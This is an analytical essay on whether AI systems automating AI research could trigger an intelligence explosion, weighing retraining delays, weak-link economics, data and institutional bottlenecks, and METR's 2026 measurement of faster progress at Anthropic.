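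The choice of measure can also mislead. Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, whereas a quantity that becomes infinite also does so on a logarithmic scale. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average number of tasks between failures is a hundred for a system that fails one task in a hundred, and infinite for a system that never fails. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one range of computer tasks, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

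Ord's theorem does not establish how short rounds can get or how much each will gain, so it cannot give the probability of a fast takeoff. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the "probably".

### The delay from retraining

Training a new model from scratch looks like the hardest step to speed up. Davidson concludes in a note that the need to retrain would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

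He first leaves training out and estimates that the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before research ran twice as fast. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If λ is one, five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25.

To double the speed of the whole round, developers also have to halve training time. They normally use a more efficient training method to get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, but they can instead use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation. That takes about half as long if the chips can share the work efficiently. It requires one extra doubling of efficiency, so the pace of progress doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20 percent. In the most extreme scenario, where research would run twice as fast after a single doubling, retraining raises the number to two,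 which slows the acceleration much more.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model for the case where they have not. In the model, AI suddenly takes over the research just after a 100-day training run, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. Half the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining the AI continuously. At first the retraining achieves little, because it is small compared with the 100 days of training already done. After 60 days, total effective training compute has risen by only 60 percent.

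| Doublings of software needed before research runs twice as fast | Months to infinity without retraining | After a 30-day first run | After a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the time an intelligence explosion takes if training runs last 100 days at the start, and doubles it if they last 30 days. In a note he presents as rough work, Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become much shorter beforehand or large gains come from methods that need no retraining.

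Ord's argument exposes a weakness in these figures. The spreadsheet assumes the AI is retrained continuously, so each better algorithm helps immediately, which allows the total to become infinite. If developers had to finish each model before using it, the spreadsheet would show far more progress in its last few months than the rounds of training could produce. The estimated delays are more informative about the early part of an explosion, before the spreadsheet requires rounds of a few days or hours.

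### Shorter runs and gains without retraining

Training runs have been getting longer, which works against an intelligence explosion because training is part of the time each round of improvement takes. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, and 1.2-fold a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds.

But developers choose how long to train, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that they would choose differently if progress were faster. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and a run keeps the ones it started with, a run of length T achieves an amount proportional to:

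T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 a year. The best run length is then about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027.

If algorithms improved ten times as fast, g would rise to about 11.3 and the best length for a run would fall to roughly a month. On the same chips, the shorter run would do only about an eighth as much computation, but better algorithms would make up the difference in a little over two months at that pace. Davidson's 30-day case seems more realistic than his 100-day one if companies anticipate the acceleration.

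According to Forethought's earlier report, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers might make the run three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If this continued, the report adds, runs could eventually approach zero length. Ord doubts that, but even a minimum of one week would allow 52 training runs a year.

Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further for particular skills), modify some of its parts, give it better tools and instructions, or rewrite the software to run faster on the same chips. Forethought cites an analysis which found that, in particular domains, a single improvement of this sort often helped a model as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times.

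These methods could make the first months of an explosion much faster than the retraining figures suggest, but it is less clear that they could sustain it. A large gain in one domain may add little to research as a whole, and developers can probably get only a limited number of improvements from a fixed model before they need a better one. Forethought concludes that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, which is reasonable if the explosion is a large but finite acceleration.

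### Making rounds longer on purpose

Companies can also lengthen a round deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legal speed limits to prevent full RSI, by which he means AI building better versions of itself without human guidance. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

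The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI will reach critical capability six generations after recursive self-improvement starts, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

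A fixed wait matters more as the rest of the round gets shorter. A 14-day wait adds about 4 percent to a one-year round, but almost half to a one-month round. If every new model had to wait, no company could complete more than 26 rounds a year, so growth through new models could not reach infinity in a finite time. But if each round doubled capability, 26 rounds would still multiply it about 67 million times. Anthropic's rule also lets older models continue the research during the wait, and improvements to a scaffold would not trigger another wait because they involve no new training.

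## Steps that still need people, data or the physical world

The rounds of improvement described so far happen almost entirely on chips. Most scientific and economic activity happens elsewhere, and even AI research depends on work outside the data centre, such as making new chips and gathering training data. If any of this work stays at human speed, it can slow down everything that depends on it.

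### The slowest link

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing and ten on a laboratory experiment. If AI makes the desk work instant, the project still takes ten weeks, so it is only ten times faster. Faster thinking can't shorten it any further, but halving the laboratory time would double the pace. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole process instead of a team of copies.

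Economists call the experiment a weak link. Desk work and experiments are complements, meaning that extra desk work cannot make up for a missing experiment. The economist Michael Kremer wrote a theory of weak links, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the shuttle exploded because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle.

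*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks automating intelligence may well speed up economic growth, but expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

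Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks and that nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, then:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes.

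| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour (a third of the economy) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle column gives the same result as the research project, a tenfold gain from making 90 percent of the work instant. At a σ of 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 1 percent larger, and doing half of all human work for free would make it less than 20 percent larger.

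These figures are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone who used to do the automated work stays idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, the economy would get 50 percent more of those tasks done. Output in the second row would then rise by nearly 80 percent instead of 19, which is a very large gain but still far from an explosion.

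Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023, however good the existing machines became. On this account, growth stayed steady because firms kept automating more tasks. But Jones and Tonetti got their rates of automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". The estimated loss also falls from 87 percent to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.

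### When no human link is left

The weak-link argument no longer applies once machines can do every task, as Aghion and colleagues found. Jones and Tonetti agree. In their model, permanently leaving even 5 percent of tasks to people would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about dates. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones summed up the results of his model with Tonetti by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". If automation continues at the pace of the whole US business sector, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and no human tasks remain at the end, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

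Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13 percent a year in 2040, a rate that doubles output in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, which doubles output in under three. The world economy has never grown at close to 13 percent a year.

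*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) breaks down experts' forecasts and reports a similar pattern, with experts disagreeing mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would progress. Better measurements of AI capability would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

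Which tasks stay human also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport, where people may prefer human athletes however well robots play. But an economy could keep its human nurses and athletes while machines took over all the work of making computers, except perhaps the electrical wiring of the buildings involved.

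GDP might then be a poor guide to how fast technology is advancing. As machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what is still expensive, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Computing already shows part of this pattern. According to Jones, computers are everywhere but account for only a few percent of US income because their prices fell so quickly.

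### Faster AI research without a faster economy

Cunningham and colleagues model this difference by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help to produce goods and services. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI progress could accelerate while the economy carried on much as before.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. The condition is:

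total elasticity of the research loops + elasticity of the pass-through > 1

The elasticity of the pass-through is negative if better algorithms help less and less outside AI research. Suppose it is −0.3 and the total elasticity of the research loops is 1.2. AI research is then above its threshold of one, and each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow about 15 percent faster. But the two elasticities add up to only 0.9, so the growth of broad capabilities slows by about 7 percent each time efficiency doubles.

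Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics, with messier fields left behind. They say it could spread if an AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence that AI research is not accelerating. It is also a poor reason for complacency, because Jones warns that weak links may hasten the harms from AI even as they delay the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

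### Theorems and drug trials

Mathematics is close to the best case for automated research. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to wait for an experiment or trust the author. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that research will speed up more in fields where results are easier to validate, and expects formal and theoretical subjects to gain most at first.

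A model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. An internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result comes with a proof in Lean.

Testing a drug takes much longer. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well. That is about 300 to 400 times as long as the 88 hours. A better model that designed the drug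 faster could not have shortened this wait, because doctors have to see what happens to patients over time.

Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes eight. If AI made the discovery instant, the whole process would take eight years instead of twelve, which is one and a half times as fast. AI can also help with parts of the testing. *Agentic Economies* suggests that software could find suitable patients by reading medical records, which now takes staff a long time. But researchers would still have to wait to see how the disease progresses in those patients. Dario Amodei, usually one of the more optimistic forecasters, agrees that some experiments have to run one after another. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme case of an AI that might wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

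Research on AI itself falls between mathematics and medicine, though closer to mathematics, because machine-learning experiments need chips and time but no patients. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) compares two systems. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, can go from an idea to a draft paper and a simulated review on its own, because its machine-learning experiments run entirely in software. Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks ideas in biomedicine, but human experts choose which of them get laboratory time.

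### A growing queue of untested ideas

If laboratories are becoming the bottleneck, untested ideas should be piling up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech group. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models.

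Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking what AI produced, and some leaned towards safer questions.

The gains are useful but modest. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and saves seven can now do what used to take 47 hours, a gain of about 18 percent. The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey comes from a company that sells AI. Growing backlogs fit the weak-link argument well, but they can also result from AI making it easy to write down ideas that were never worth testing. The main finding is still believable, since bottlenecks should differ from field to field and a quarter of the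 scientists reported shrinking backlogs.

In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Use was concentrated in reading and writing, which accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Among those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be enthusiasts.

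Better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of laboratory time. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and five of them work. If AI could pick better ideas, so that 20 worked, the laboratory would make four times as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends choosing experiments by their plausibility, their cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Even perfect choices could not produce more than 100 successes from 100 tests, but in fields where most experiments fail, there may be a lot of room for improvement.

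Human checking can also limit progress in fields that need no laboratory. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions appear publicly under their authors' names. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at earlier meetings.

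Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result matters or whether anyone understands it. This is a serious problem for human scientists. It may matter less when AI systems do AI research, because they can build on a theorem that no person has read. AI companies could stop requiring that people understand each step, which would speed up research but make it harder to notice when something had gone wrong.

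### Data that nobody has collected

AI systems also need data to learn from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Patel and Han ran experiments that support his claim, and they attributed a larger share of recent gains to better data than to better models. If Millidge is right, an AI that was very good at designing algorithms could still run short of data.

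How soon data becomes a constraint depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-off gain. Data for the later stages of training is easier to expand, and AI could help make it. For mathematics and code, a model can write many problems, attempt them all and keep the answers that pass a check. Companies also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and gets a score.

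Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that this would be enough even for AI research. He told Transformer that the work takes many skills that people learn from experience, such as choosing good experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting a useful first dataset would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He thinks such delays would add up to several years.

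Tom Davidson replied that an AI able to do its own research would soon find a way to learn from far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Developers could then train an AI mostly in simulations and use a small amount of real-world data to check that its skills carried over. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects that "the market economy will find a way".

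The comparison with teenagers is weaker than it looks, because a new driver has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move. Still, it shows that a much more efficient method of learning can exist. Reed replies that inventing such a method is the sort of work automated researchers will be worst at, but no experiment has settled whether that is true.

AI companies cannot always get the data quickly by spending more, either. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read. Designing them takes experts in such attacks, and there are only a limited number to hire. McIntyre says a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

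I think Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for AI research. AI companies already record much of what their researchers and agents do, so their data on how to do AI research grows every month. Nobody has a comparable record of how technicians run a chip factory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to delay broad capabilities than narrow ones.

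### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect the delays to come largely from firms, professions and regulators, which take a long time to change how they work.

Self-driving cars are one of their examples. AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours because it could play against itself as fast as its chips allowed. As Transformer retells the case, developers of self-driving cars also relied on learning by repetition, but it took them decades. Unlike a lost chess game, a crash can kill someone, so developers had to show on real roads that each new version was safe before it could drive more widely.

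Early figures from businesses fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Public opposition can also cause delays. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

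AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for other firms, and they don't need a licence for an agent that rewrites training code. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has risen steeply, which is evidence against slow adoption there. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is therefore strong for hospitals and roads but weaker for AI companies, where a software intelligence explosion would begin. Institutions could still slow such an explosion by blocking data centres or imposing waits like the one Amodei proposes.

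Competition may also shorten the delays, because new firms built around AI can take customers from established firms that are slow to reorganise. This works well in advertising or software but much less well in medicine, where a start-up needs the same trials as established firms.

### The loop through revenue, chips and robots

The links to the outside world that slow AI progress can also speed it up. When AI becomes more useful, companies earn more from it or raise money more easily. They spend the money on chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one in which AI improves algorithms, but it does not depend on a fixed stock of chips.

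Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds the economic loops to the loop through research. On their inputs, with labour as a third of research effort, the research loop came to about 0.19, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.81. Let y be the percentage by which one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a company's budget, written as a decimal. Extra training compute then adds 6.5 × y. If computing power makes up the other two thirds of research effort, extra compute for research adds about 4.3 × y. Leaving data aside:

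(6.5 + 4.3) × y = 0.81, so y = 0.075

Each point would have to raise the budget by about 7.5 percent, which compounds to a little over threefold across the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and more than a year separated the two models, so it seems a single company could reach the threshold.

It would be much harder for the whole industry to reach. Some of the revenue came from customers discovering what older models could already do, and much of the spending comes from investors betting on future progress. One company can also buy more chips without much affecting their price, but if every company tries to, prices rise until chipmakers build more factories.

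*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, shows how loops that are too weak on their own can sustain each other. In the case of two fields, such as software and chips, each field has a shortfall equal to one minus the strength of its own loop. Growth accelerates if the product of the two links between the fields exceeds the product of their shortfalls.

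If software has a strength of 0.8 and chips 0.5, they fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.5, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.1. If a 1 percent advance in each field raises the flow of advances in the other by 0.3 percent, the two links multiply to 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so growth slows down. With links of 0.4 percent, the product is 0.16, which is more than 0.1, so growth accelerates even though it would not in either field alone.

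This explains how a little automation outside software could make a large difference. In the paper's simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result in the paper if machines take over tasks fast enough. The outcome in Jones and Tonetti's model also depends on how quickly machines take over human tasks. The six-year figure is not a reliable forecast, because the simulation projects recent trends in AI progress far beyond anything observed.

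Companies can add chips quickly while they use existing designs and factories, but the next generation of chip-printing machines could take decades. Even a data centre requires builders and electricians, and companies can't copy these workers the way they copy software.

Robots could change that if they could build data centres, run chip factories and make more robots. Extra output would then pay for more workers of every kind, as in Trammell and Korinek's case where machines do both the research and the production. But the first robots would have to come from factories run by people and learn physical skills for which little data exists, so this part of the loop would start slowly.

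Funding for AI could run out before robots can do the physical work. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, one of their co-authors, on the possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP". An industry that spent 1 percent of world output and tripled its spending every year would need 81 percent after four years if output stayed the same. For the industry to keep growing at that pace, AI would have to make the rest of the economy grow much faster too, including its weak links.

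## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Forecasters have had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop mostly from public data, while the companies kept the most useful figures private. In late 2026, an outside group saw some of those figures at one leading company, Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The group, METR, published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

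The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The gap may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

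METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. AI cannot yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

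Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out how strong the self-improvement loop is and what might stop it.

Anthropic had reasons to want both a high and a low estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. It was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of its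 risk report, the company called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

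Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have been trying to find a large number. He also notes that someone looking only at released models could see a jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

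A new technique can produce a similar change even if AI systems do none of the research. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the faster trend to early 2024, so METR's baseline already includes it and the recent acceleration is on top of it. Still, the earlier speedup shows that a single technical change can double the rate of progress.

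Faster progress on benchmarks may also overstate progress on real work. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic checks.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate the uplift for each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

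The first step is to separate algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If Jared Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress, the lower half of that range would be more likely.

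Cotra's second step uses the gain in algorithms to estimate the gain in labour. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, that the elasticity of substitution between them is one, and that experimental compute has stayed on its old path. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so multiplying output by 2 to 3 requires multiplying labour by 4 to 9. The next table keeps her first step but changes these assumptions, using values from the debate over computing power.

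| Assumption about labour and experimental compute | Labour uplift if algorithms improve 2× as fast | If 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55, σ = 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with experimental compute at twice its old trend | 2 | 4.2 |
| Labour has a weight of one third, σ = 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited | Impossible |

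METR's finding is useful evidence about bottlenecks because of the last row, where σ is one half. In that case, even unlimited labour could not make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, so a severe shortage of experiments is hard to reconcile with Cotra's first step. The other rows all remain possible. The third row shows that the result depends heavily on experimental compute, which METR's statement about *training* compute does not cover.

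Cotra's third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep the new pace. With this adjustment, she guesses that the required uplift is about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose that algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year, that the return to research is one and that parallel researchers don't duplicate work. After six months at double speed, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been, and keeping up that speed needs 1.7 times as much research effort. If labour has half the weight in research effort, that takes three times as much labour, so the required uplift rises from 4 to 12. If algorithms improve three times as fast, it rises from 9 to 81. Nobody has reported an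 uplift close to 81, so either algorithms have not sped up that much or the return to research is greater than one.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models, and Cotra is struck by how well this matches her own estimate. The match only weakly confirms the estimate, because her method could have produced almost any number from 4 to 80. She also stresses that a tenfold uplift is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because it is as if each researcher lived ten days for every day that passed outside.

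### The comparison with September's calibration

Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself. They used a fourfold uplift spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In their formula, research effort would have to rise by this much over the same 16 points:

e^(16/6.5) = 11.7

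With their rounded threshold of 15 percent per point, the result is 11. This is calculated from their inputs, and nobody has measured such a rise. An uplift of 10 or 12 isn't directly comparable to it, because uplift is the gain in what people produce. Labour is only part of research effort, so effort rises by less than uplift does.

If labour has half the weight, a tenfold uplift raises research effort only 3.2-fold. Raising it 11.7-fold through labour alone would require an uplift of about 137-fold, or about 1,600-fold if labour has a third of the weight. The September formula gives a loop strength of 0.94 for Cotra's tenfold uplift if labour is the whole of research effort, and 0.47 if it is half. Even these figures are slightly too high, because the tenfold uplift comes from newer models that probably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

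The average could still hide a recent rise. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March 2026 and, informally, about 12 by November. If both figures are right, labour tripled in roughly eight months. Giving labour half the weight in research effort, total effort rose 1.7-fold. That meets the threshold if the models gained fewer than about 3.6 points over the same period. They probably gained at least twice that, because the previous 16 points came at roughly one a month and progress has since sped up. On these figures the loop is still below the threshold, but the two surveys may not have asked the same question.

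The higher uplift therefore does not overturn the September result, though Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill had already called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

### Code, decisions and discoveries

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is the best-known figure for what AI adds to a researcher's work. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's products, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

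Eight times the code does not make a researcher eight times as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what it does imply. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up nothing else, then:

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The result hardly changes if coding and other research work are harder to substitute for each other. Researchers would then move time from coding to whatever was holding them up, so they could write eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding far more than eightfold. The time saved would go into their other work. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, code output could at most have doubled, no matter how fast coding became. An eightfold rise is therefore some evidence against the strictest kind of weak link inside a researcher's own job.

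That conclusion depends on the new code being as valuable as the old. AI tends to use more lines for the same function. In METR's trial with programmers in early 2025, the central estimate was 1.8 times as many, which would reduce the uplift at Anthropic to about 2. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa estimates the uplift at about 2.5. In July, he estimated that overall progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5, perhaps within a year, and METR reported a doubling four months later.

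Judgement is harder to measure than code. Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This is an important result because many sceptics expected humans to keep their advantage in judgement longest, but it does not show that Claude can choose a research programme. A person still did better in more than a third of the cases, and many good decisions later in a project may not make up for a few bad ones early on.

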